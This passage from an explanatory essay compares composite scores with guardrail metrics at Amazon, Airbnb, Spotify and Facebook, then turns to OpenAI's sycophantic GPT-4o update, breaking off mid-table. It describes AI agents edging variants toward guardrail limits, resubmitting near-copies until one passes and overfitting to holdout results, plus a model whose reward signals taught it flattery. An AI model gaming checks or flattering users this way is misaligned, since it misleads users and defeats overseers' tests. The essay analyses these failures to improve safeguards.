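When L′ is too low, the score overstates each campaign's value in proportion to the unsubscribes it causes. A company that picks the highest-scoring campaign out of thousands will therefore tend to choose one that earns a lot but drives many people away.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, deployed a system that uses recent outcomes to set the number of ads for each query on a platform with 22.3 million users. It balanced revenue and conversions better than the fixed settings they compared it with. But recent outcomes cannot include user reactions that take months to develop, so such a system needs a separate estimate of that delayed harm.

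### The case for and against a composite

Amazon's formula sets the trade-off between revenue and unsubscribes with one figure, L, the price of an unsubscribe. Each campaign therefore gets a single score, and people can dispute and improve that price. Kohavi and colleagues expect a company to revise its OEC several times. The formula also gives a team credit for cutting the unsubscribe rate from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, which a guardrail set at 1 percent would not.

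As with any weighted score, though, a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. At $5 per unsubscribe, a campaign could drive away 40,000 of its 100,000 recipients and still pass if it earned more than $200,000. That would be a good trade if each unsubscribe really cost $5. But that figure may not hold at such a scale, because an estimate based on campaigns that lose 1 or 2 percent of recipients is weak evidence about one that loses 40 percent. Such a campaign has probably also damaged the company's reputation with many who stayed.

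Google notes a similar limit in its slides, saying it can predict blindness "under small variations" of the short-term metrics. It also describes using simulation to search possible auction designs, which could easily produce larger variations. Google runs long-term experiments to validate its settings, but if each takes about three months, it can check only a small fraction of the designs a simulation can generate.

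A company can keep the price for ordinary cases and add a limit on the total loss. In the e-mail example, it could reject any campaign that loses more than 3 percent of recipients, whatever the revenue, because it has no evidence that $5 is the right price beyond that point.

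## Airbnb and Spotify: rules that stop a launch

A limit such as "lose no more than 3 percent of recipients" applies to the true loss, but a company sees only the loss its test measured. In the earlier example of a question-answering service, the tolerance was a 0.2 percent drop in return visits. Variant B's measured drop was 0.1 percent, but the true drop could have been 0.3 percent. Airbnb handles this uncertainty by sending doubtful launches to reviewers, while Spotify asks for statistical evidence that any loss is within the tolerance.

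### Airbnb's three guardrails

Teams at Airbnb have different goals, such as preventing fraud or raising revenue, and a team can launch a change that improves its own metric without noticing that it harms another team's. InfoQ's *Airbnb* summarizes an account by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at Airbnb, of the company-wide guardrail system used to detect such launches. In the table, G is the measured percentage change in a metric, SE is the standard error of that change, and t is Airbnb's threshold for the metric.

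| Guardrail | A launch passes if | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | G > −t | Find large losses |
| Power | SE < 0.8 × t | Make sure the test was big enough to find them |
| Statistically significant negative | G is not significantly below zero | Find small losses in sensitive metrics, such as revenue |

The power guardrail stops a team from passing because its test was too small to show harm. The factor of 0.8 is adjustable. If a test only just meets the power guardrail and the errors are normally distributed, a harmless change has an 11 percent chance of failing the impact guardrail, and a change whose true loss is twice the threshold has an 11 percent chance of passing it. If variant B's true loss were 0.3 percent, it would pass 27 percent of the time.

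Lowering the factor to 0.4 would cut B's chance to 11 percent, but the test would need four times as many users. Even then, a change whose true loss equals the threshold would pass half the time, because the impact guardrail compares the estimate with the threshold without allowing a margin for error.

The third guardrail adds little in small tests. At the 0.8 setting, a loss has to reach about 1.6 times the threshold before it is statistically significant, and by then the impact guardrail has already flagged it. Once the standard error falls below about half the threshold, the third guardrail can flag losses that the impact guardrail would allow.

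Airbnb can also raise the threshold for experiments that cover a smaller share of its users, which would otherwise have to run longer. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, tests of different sizes would finish in about the same time if the threshold were

t / √c

where c is the share of users covered. With a threshold of 0.5 percent at full coverage, a test on 10 percent of users would have a threshold of about 1.6 percent.

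Whether that is safe depends on why the coverage is low. If the change affects a page that only 10 percent of users visit, a 1.6 percent loss among them is roughly a 0.16 percent loss for the whole company. But if the company tests a change on 10 percent of users and then launches it to everyone, the loss for the whole company is 1.6 percent. A company with thousands of variants has a reason to make each test small, and in the second case smaller tests would mean looser guardrails.

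### What happens to a flagged launch

A launch that fails any of Airbnb's guardrails goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders for review. According to InfoQ, the system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb eventually stops about 5 of them. The other 20 or so presumably go ahead.

Many of those 20 may have been false alarms. If Airbnb checked ten independent metrics, each with the 11 percent false-alarm rate above, a harmless change would fail at least one of them 67 percent of the time. With that many false alarms, a veto would block most good changes, so review makes sense. Reviewers may also have accepted some real losses in exchange for larger gains. The figures don't show how often that happened, or how many harmful launches the system failed to flag.

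People can review 25 launches a month with some care, but they would have 1,000 to review if the company ran 40 times as many experiments and flagged the same share. According to *AgentX* (2026), the video platform Kuaishou nevertheless uses its guardrails mainly to flag risks for human review, even when AI agents propose the changes.

### Spotify's test for an acceptable loss

Mårten Schultzberg and two colleagues set out Spotify's launch rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Spotify's experimentation platform, Confidence, recommends a launch only if

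1. at least one success metric is significantly better,
2. every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior,
3. no metric is significantly worse, and
4. no check on the test itself, such as the comparison of group sizes, has failed.

The second condition reverses the usual burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes that the variant does no harm and looks for evidence against that, so a small test will often find none. A non-inferiority test assumes that the variant lowers the metric by at least the tolerance, τ. The variant passes only if the data contradict that assumption. With a 5 percent error rate, it must satisfy

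G − 1.645 × SE > −τ

The left-hand side is the lower end of a confidence interval, roughly the worst result still consistent with the data. For variant B to pass with its measured loss of 0.1 percent, the standard error must be below 0.061 percentage points. Airbnb's power guardrail allows a standard error of up to 0.16 points, so Spotify's test needs about seven times as many users. If B's true loss were 0.3 percent, its chance of passing would fall from 27 percent under Airbnb's rules to about 1 in 2,000 under Spotify's.

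Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* also describes checking a guardrail with an inferiority test, which the variant fails only if the metric is significantly worse. This test needs no additional users. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* recommends it to teams new to guardrails because it doesn't require them to choose a tolerance, which beginners often do badly.

The following table shows each test's result at different experiment sizes, with the measured loss fixed at 0.4 percent and the tolerance at 1 percent.

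| Standard error | Relative number of users | Inferiority test | Airbnb's guardrails | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | passes | flagged: test too small | fails |
| 0.5 | 3 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.3 | 9 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.1 | 81 | fails | flagged: significant loss | passes |

A team can pass the inferiority test by running a small experiment, so the test creates the wrong incentive on its own. The non-inferiority test gives teams a reason to collect more data. Spotify's full rule uses both tests, so only the launch with a standard error of 0.3 would pass.

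The extra check rejects the variant in the largest experiment, even though the data show that the loss is within the tolerance. Schultzberg and his colleagues defend the check because teams choose their own tolerances and may set them too wide. If a test shows a clear loss that is still within the tolerance, somebody should ask whether that loss is acceptable.

The main drawback of non-inferiority testing is the number of users it needs. For two groups of equal size, the requirement is approximately

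users per group = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / τ²

Here σ is the metric's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean. The value z₁ depends on the accepted false positive rate and is 1.645 for 5 percent. The value z₂ depends on the power, which here is the probability that a harmless variant passes, and is 0.842 for 80 percent. Halving the tolerance quadruples the required number of users.

*Neutral Is Not Free*, by researchers at Meta, reports that it is notoriously difficult to get enough users for non-inferiority tests, because acceptable tolerances are typically much smaller than the gains companies test for. Practitioners therefore often abandon these tests and instead check how the confidence interval overlaps with zero, sometimes with an added limit on the standard error, such as Airbnb's power guardrail.

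### Why guardrails need more power

When a company tests many metrics, chance alone will make some of them look better. With eight independent metrics and a 5 percent error rate for each, a useless variant has a 34 percent chance of appearing to improve at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of metrics. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that this number should not include guardrails.

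A variant can launch by improving any one of its success metrics, so each additional success metric raises the chance that it launches by luck. Additional guardrails don't raise that chance, because the variant has to pass all of them and each is another way to fail. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, a company should therefore divide a 5 percent significance level by two and test each success metric at 2.5 percent. Dividing by all twelve metrics would give about 0.4 percent and make real improvements harder to detect.

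A guardrail is supposed to stop a launch that brings a true gain on one metric but unacceptable harm elsewhere. Schultzberg therefore goes too far when he says that launching is correct if a success metric has truly improved, even when a guardrail passed by mistake. The mathematical result doesn't depend on this claim. If a variant's true loss on one guardrail is at least the tolerance, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that guardrail, and it cannot launch without passing.

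The requirement to pass everything also blocks good variants. Suppose a company has one success metric and five guardrails, all independent, and each test has 80 percent power. A variant that delivers the planned improvement and harms nothing will launch with probability

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

so the company misses about three out of four such variants. Schultzberg and his colleagues correct for this by dividing the accepted failure rate by the number of guardrails plus one. Each test in the example is then allowed to fail a good variant 20/6 ≈ 3.3 percent of the time, which means it needs 96.7 percent power. For the same tolerance, this takes nearly twice as many users as 80 percent power.

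They tested the correction in simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails. When all the metrics were independent, the rule recommended a good variant 25.5 percent of the time without the correction and 85.9 percent with it. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the correction was more cautious than necessary and raised the figure from 61.8 to 95.2 percent. The independent case seems closer to practice, at least at Spotify, where Schultzberg examined 1,296 recent experiments and found that the correlation between metrics was close to zero in those that tested several variants.

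The same analysis found a median of four guardrails per experiment, so the loss of power is a practical concern. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that the company counts a neutral result as informative only if the test had enough power on every metric. By the company's definition, it learned something useful from about 64 percent of its experiments. The rest had faulty setups, ended early or lacked power. Even with 696 million users at the time, Spotify struggled to test all its ideas precisely.

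Statistical power also affects which guardrails a company uses. Schultzberg and his colleagues observe that teams hesitate to add certain guardrails because the experiment would then need too many users. A team with a tight schedule has a reason to leave out noisy metrics, which leaves whatever those metrics measure unprotected.

### How firm the rule is

Spotify's rule is written as a veto, but it produces only a recommendation. Spotify says that when a guardrail metric gets worse, the team may accept the loss if the gain is worth it. This makes the rule closer to Airbnb's than the formula suggests. The important difference is who decides. Airbnb brings in the teams whose metrics would suffer, whereas a team that judges its own launch has an interest in finding the loss acceptable.

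Spotify tries to limit this in other ways. Every experiment must include a set of company-wide guardrails, and experiments on a shared part of the app must also include guardrails specific to that part. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, advises teams to define their guardrails before they see the results, because afterwards they will explain away every loss.

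The 42 percent in that title is, according to the post, the share of experiments Spotify rolls back after guardrails detect harm. But the post, which also promotes Confidence to other companies, goes on to include changes that merely failed to improve their target metric. The share that guardrails alone stopped must be smaller, and the post doesn't give it.

### From one launch to a thousand

Spotify's 5 percent limit applies to each variant separately. If a company tests 1,000 variants whose true loss on one guardrail exactly equals the tolerance, up to 50 of them will pass that guardrail on average. Some of those will fail on other metrics, but the success metrics may not remove many, particularly if the same feature causes both the gain and the harm.

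The guardrail catches larger losses much more reliably. If each test has 80 percent power and the true loss is one and a half times the tolerance, about 2 of 1,000 variants pass. At twice the tolerance, about 2 of 100,000 do. So even in a very large search, a serious loss is unlikely to pass a well-designed guardrail, provided the metric records it.

A large search is more likely to find variants close to the limit. Suppose that sending more notifications raises clicks but steadily lowers return visits. Among the variants that pass, the one with the most clicks will tend to be the closest to the limit. An AI agent that keeps increasing clicks will get near the limit, while people who make a few cautious changes may never do so.

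An agent might also resubmit nearly the same variant many times. If the variant's true loss equals the tolerance and the company tests 20 near-copies on separate groups of users, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the guardrail. Spotify's corrections account for testing several metrics in one experiment, but not for repeated attempts.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), a paper on replacing an AI model already in use, describes a remedy in which the company fixes a total error rate in advance and divides it among the attempts. With 20 attempts and a total of 5 percent, each test would have an error rate of 0.25 percent and need about twice as many users. The company also has to recognize that 20 variants with different names are attempts at the same thing.

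### Small losses add up

Statistical errors are only part of the problem, because a company can make every decision correctly and still end up with a worse product. If 100 launches each lower a metric by 0.1 percent, the metric falls to

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

of its original value, a loss of 9.5 percent. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, each of those launches was acceptable by the company's own standard. If the company used Spotify's power correction for one success metric and five guardrails, each variant would have had about an 87 percent chance of passing this guardrail.

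Spotify's separate check for significant harm wouldn't help much here. In an experiment of the planned size, a loss small enough to pass the non-inferiority test is also too small to fail the harm check. It blocks these losses only when an experiment is much larger than planned.

The gains that justify the launches may also be smaller than they appear. Schultzberg cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. About 70 percent of the true effects were zero, and between 18 and 25 percent of the statistically significant results were false discoveries. A company that launches because of a false discovery has no gain to offset the loss it tolerated.

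Some launches aren't meant to improve a metric. Companies move code to new systems, upgrade software and reduce the computing resources a feature uses. *Neutral Is Not Free* reports that these neutral launches make up a growing share of experiments as ideas and code become easier to produce. They may bring savings, but for the metrics that users care about, they mostly carry a risk of loss.

One remedy is a cumulative budget. The company might allow a metric to fall by 1 percent in a year and subtract each launch's estimated loss until the budget runs out. But the estimates for launched variants are biased, because variants are more likely to pass when noise makes their losses look small. In the example above, the average measured loss of the launched variants would be about 0.066 percent instead of 0.1 percent. After 100 launches, the company would have recorded a total loss of about 6 percent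 when the true loss was 9.5 percent.

Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* describes the same bias in gains, the optimizer's curse accumulated over many launches. A company that adds up the measured effects of launched features can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved unless it first shrinks the estimates by the right amount.

A company could instead shrink the tolerance as the number of launches grows, but this soon becomes impractical. To limit the total loss from 100 launches to about 1 percent, it would need a tolerance of 0.01 percent for each. A test with that tolerance needs 2,500 times as many users as one with a tolerance of 0.5 percent.

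*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* also suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference. If each new version has to be within 0.5 percent of the original, losses cannot build up unnoticed, as they can when each version is compared only with the one before it. A product with many teams can apply this idea by using a holdout group.

### How holdout groups measure the total

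In the usual design, a company keeps 1 to 5 percent of users on the old product for weeks or months, then compares them with everyone else. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* explains why adding up the results of individual tests doesn't give the same answer. One feature may cancel part of another's benefit, or two features may win over the same users, so the sum counts them twice.

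Some changes do harm only in combination. Spotify gives the example of a new sign-up process, a new recommendation algorithm and a reorganized settings page that each did well in their own tests. The sign-up process created expectations that the recommendations then contradicted, and the new settings page made it harder for users to adjust them. A holdout comparison could reveal this problem, which none of the separate tests would show.

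Spotify has used a slightly different design. According to Spotify (2020), it creates a new holdout group at the start of each quarter and keeps those users out of that quarter's experiments. At the end of the quarter, it runs one final test within the group. Spotify's *Search Journey Towards Better Experimentation Practices* describes this test as giving some of the held-out users all the launched changes and the others none.

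The final test isolates the launched changes well, because both groups used the old product all quarter. But users who receive all the changes at the end have had little time to learn from them. If a change gradually teaches people to ignore ads, as in Google's studies, a short final test will miss most of the effect. The usual design can capture it, because most users have had the new product for months.

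### What a holdout group can detect

A holdout group is good at finding a large total loss. Suppose a service has 10 million users, holds out 2 percent of them, and measures a metric whose standard deviation is twice its mean. The holdout has an 80 percent chance of detecting a total change of about 1.3 percent. It would easily reveal the 9.5 percent loss from 100 launches, even though no single test had shown it.

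Spotify's design splits the same 200,000 people between the two sides of the final test, so the smallest change it can reliably detect is about 2.5 percent. In either design the company could hold out more users, but those users would also go without the improvements.

In this example, about 13 harmful launches, at 0.1 percent each, have to accumulate before the usual design is likely to detect the damage. A human team might take a year to reach 13, but an automated system could pass that in a week and reach 100 before anyone reads the quarterly result. A company that launches faster therefore also needs to check its holdout more often.

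When a loss appears, the company has to withdraw launches, one at a time or in groups, to find the cause. But the comparison measures only the net effect, so harmful launches may not produce a visible loss. If some launches raised return visits by 12 percent and others lowered them by 9.5 percent, the company would see a gain of about 1 percent and have no reason to look for the harmful ones.

Keeping the group separate is difficult too. If one team forgets to exclude the held-out users, they receive part of the new product and the measured difference shrinks. Other people can also affect them, for instance when a friend who has a new feature changes what they see. Companies usually replace the group after a while so that the same people don't miss improvements indefinitely, but then they have to start measuring slow harms from the beginning again.

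*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to expand experiments in stages, recommends long holdouts for individual features only when they have a clear purpose, such as a strong reason to think that users will respond differently over time. It reports that companies usually leave these holdouts running for a long time and end them without learning anything. A search process that makes many small changes gives a company a clear purpose for a holdout on the whole programme, but not for one on every feature.

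Holdouts are also less suited to systems that keep adapting. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) gives the example of marketing messages. A company can use a holdout of people who never receive messages to learn whether sending messages is better than sending none, but it wants to know whether its latest way of choosing messages is better than the previous one.

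The paper also warns that a company can overfit to the holdout by using it repeatedly to adjust the system. The people in the holdout differ slightly from everyone else by chance. If an AI agent receives the holdout result after each round and keeps the changes that improve it, some of the improvement will come from fitting those differences. To get an independent check, the company has to keep the detailed results from the agent and use a new group after any result that has influenced the search.

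## Facebook: a composite score and a protected engagement metric

Airbnb's and Spotify's rules enforce whichever metrics a company lists, so whom they protect depends on the list. In 2018 Facebook began ordering its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the app, by a composite score it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In 2020 a Facebook team found a way to show people fewer posts that users considered bad for the world. The change also made people open the app less often, and the company launched a weaker version.

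Most of the public evidence on the score comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

### What the score counted

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on a review of the documents, reports that the company feared users might eventually leave.

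The public explanation was about users' well-being. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would prioritize posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, one employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

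Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the weights for the first half of 2018 from an internal note.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the closeness of the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different scale, with 30 points for event replies.)

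Even after the discount, a long comment from a stranger earned 9 points. If a post started a quarrel in which 100 strangers each wrote one long comment, those comments would earn it 900 points, as much as 900 likes at full value. The score depended on how long a comment was and who wrote it, but not on whether it was friendly.

Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how much each response encouraged people to keep posting, which is different from how much a reader gains. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the surveys did not appear to cover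 the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman said that the score was based on a significant amount of research and that the company had run three tests before launch.

### What happened to publishers and parties

The change worked by most of the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. It also raised revenue, according to an internal note from November 2019. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

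That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the score rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher then found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also checked 13 other publishers and sites and saw that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation gave publishers a reason to provoke negative comments, though it doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks.

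Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to its algorithm. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Polish parties described a "social civil war" online.

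These accounts come from the parties themselves, which have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The independent figures are no more conclusive. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, which could explain it. Facebook replied that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

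Some later research supports the company on this point. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes three experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 US election. Changing people's feeds for three months altered what they saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably change their attitudes.

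However, those experiments cannot settle the parties' complaint. When a company randomizes users, a party writes the same posts for both groups, so comparing the groups cannot reveal any effect on what parties write. Facebook's tests before launch had the same limitation if they randomized users in the usual way. In such a test, a guardrail on hostile posts could have detected the feed showing more of the existing ones, but not parties writing more.

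### Cutting the weight of anger

Facebook applied the five-point weight to all five reactions it had added beside the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes press coverage for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger. But weighting the reactions equally was itself a problem, because people used different reactions on different kinds of posts.

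*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, traces the changes to Facebook's reaction weights. Facebook cut all the reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company also rejected a staff proposal that year to give different emotions different weights. In 2020 it cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set anger to zero and raised love and sad to two. A planning document shows that the team had asked communications staff whether zero or 0.5 points for anger would be easier to defend in public.

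After the last cut, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook did not change.

Removing the weight on angry reactions may have had so little effect on engagement because there were few of them compared with likes. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, and ignoring the multipliers for closeness, angry reactions would have supplied only about 3 percent as many points as likes. They mattered mainly on the harmful posts where they were concentrated. The company had evidence of the problem for at least nine months before it removed the weight.

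Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and limit such abuse. One of the team's tools was halving a suspect post's score to demote it. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

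### The "bad for the world" experiments

For the later experiments, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had reached many people. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts with a predicted rating of bad.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the results for the New York Times in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. The second version left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

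The evidence for different parts of this story varies in strength, as does the evidence for related decisions.

| Claim | Source | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in sessions led the team to try a weaker version | Internal summary, which the Times quotes | It never changes News Feed solely because of time spent |
| Staff often had to show that fixes for misinformation would not hurt growth | Several unnamed employees | The people talking to the Times had no authority over decisions |
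| Policy executives vetoed notices telling users they had interacted with false news, fearing that more would go to people who shared right-wing sites | Two unnamed people | The tool worked less well than hoped |
| Zuckerberg would not launch a curb on reshares if it materially reduced MSI | Memo by Anna Stepanov, who briefed him | None reported on this remark |

The summary is good evidence of why the team changed its design. The Times gives no figures for either version, and the summary does not say that an executive rejected the first one. The summary also does not describe a formal guardrail or a tolerance. In practice, sessions still worked as a guardrail, because a drop in sessions was enough to make the team redesign a change it otherwise considered good.

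The Stepanov memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, concerns a separate proposal. MSI included a boost for posts that people were likely to keep resharing down a long chain. Facebook removed it for political and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Stepanov's team wanted to go further. Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but by her account he ruled out launching it if it would materially reduce MSI, the score Facebook had introduced to improve the feed.

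### Whose interests a guardrail protects

Suppose, using invented figures, that the strong version had cut views of "bad for the world" posts by 20 percent and sessions by 0.4 percent, while the weak version had cut those views by 8 percent and left sessions unchanged. Under a guardrail that allows no loss of sessions, the company would choose the weak version. With a composite score, it would make the same choice only if it valued the 0.4 percent of sessions more than the extra 12 points of reduction. That might be a reasonable judgement, but somebody would have to state and defend it, whereas the guardrail lets the company choose without asking how much harm it will accept to keep a session.

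Guardrails also protect only the metrics a company chooses. The team had to show that sessions did not fall, but the Times mentions no rule that "bad for the world" posts must not rise. If the company had made those posts a guardrail too, a variant that increased sessions by spreading them would have failed. An automated search with only the sessions rule would keep such variants and discard the strong demotion along with variants that lowered sessions without any benefit.

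Facebook wants people to return, users want a feed they value, and other people may suffer if a post spreads a false rumour about them. The number of sessions measures Facebook's interest directly and users' interest only in part. It can leave out the harm to other people altogether, because someone harmed by a rumour may not use Facebook. Users can also enjoy a post they rate as bad for the world, so even a very long test might show no fall in sessions.

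### The case for protecting sessions

Facebook still had good reasons to worry about a drop in sessions. Bing treats sessions per user as a sign that people are satisfied, and a fall at Facebook could mean the model was hiding posts people wanted. The model's predictions were imperfect, and users may call a true report of a massacre "bad for the world". In the debate over emojis, one employee argued that posts provoking anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

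Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* includes an internal Facebook presentation from 2018 that gives another reason. Its author wrote that people preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones and that usage dropped at once when the company switched ranking off. A company that ignored such a drop could make its product worse while believing it had improved it. The author also thought that ranking lowered the quality of people's experience in other ways, though colleagues disagreed about that.

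Facebook also had a commercial reason to protect engagement. Advertising supplied nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and people who leave don't see ads or benefit from a better feed.

These arguments justify looking carefully at a fall in sessions, but not assuming that it is permanent or reflects lower quality. A session on a social network can begin because a notification interrupted someone or because a stranger insulted them. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. The company suspected that the apparent trade-off between satisfaction and usage might be temporary, so it ran the test for a year. A guardrail on short-term usage would have blocked the change, but usage slowly recovered, and by the end people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

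Whether sessions would also have recovered under the strong demotion model is unknown. The Times does not report a long test of it.

### How Meta now uses what people tell it

Facebook judged even the MSI score by its effect on sessions. In early 2019, according to the documents Metz reviewed, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook has since moved far from the purpose it announced in 2018. In the US government's antitrust case against Meta, a federal court found in November 2025 that Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends, as SpaceDaily reported.

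The government argued that negative user surveys and too little investment in friends' content pointed to a decline in quality. The court disagreed and found that Meta's products had continuously improved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. The court judged the products as a whole, so its finding doesn't show how Meta decides on a change that improves survey answers but reduces usage.

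In Meta's *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large social platform that they do not name. Users saw one question after a video, and the researchers tested how much the answer improved a prediction of whether that person would return the next day.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other user data | 78.0% |
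| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus how well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| The same, plus how likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

The researchers chose the last question and built a model to predict the answers. The feed then promoted videos with high predicted answers and demoted those with low ones. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026, and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users.

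The result is encouraging, because users reported less bad content without opening the app less. But the selection rule favours the question that best predicts return visits. "Was this video worth your time?" measures more directly what the user got from the video, but it was useless by this rule. If people keep returning to videos they regard as a waste of time, the rule gives Meta no reason to act on their answers.

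Meta does use one of the other questions in Facebook's short-video feed. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the feed now modestly boosts videos that a model expects to match the user's interests, and demotes poor matches. The model learns from daily surveys. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports that every deployed use of the model improved its "tier 0" retention metrics, apparently its most important ones.

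In both of these projects, survey answers and return visits improved together, so Meta did not have to choose between them, as it did in the "bad for the world" experiments. Neither project's write-up describes a launch in which Meta accepted fewer return visits to get better survey answers.

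## OpenAI: a ChatGPT update that passed its tests and a later model that did not

Facebook's team could see its two measures diverge, because one came from surveys and the other from visits. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such warning from its metrics about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, and only staff who had tried it raised doubts. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. In September 2026 the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding a different fault in internal tests.

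Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The programmer Willison's favourite example, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, is a Reddit post about ChatGPT praising an absurd business idea. According to the more detailed of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went beyond flattery and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

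### What changed in training

OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The weighted sum of these signals resembles an overall evaluation criterion, except that it shapes the model before anyone tests it.

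The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this could happen, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

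| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.77** | 0.63 |
| 20% | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on user feedback passes one third. If the weight starts at 10 percent and three changes each add 10 points, any one or two of them look harmless because the weight stays at or below 30 percent. All three together raise it to 40 percent, and the model learns to flatter.

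OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
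| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
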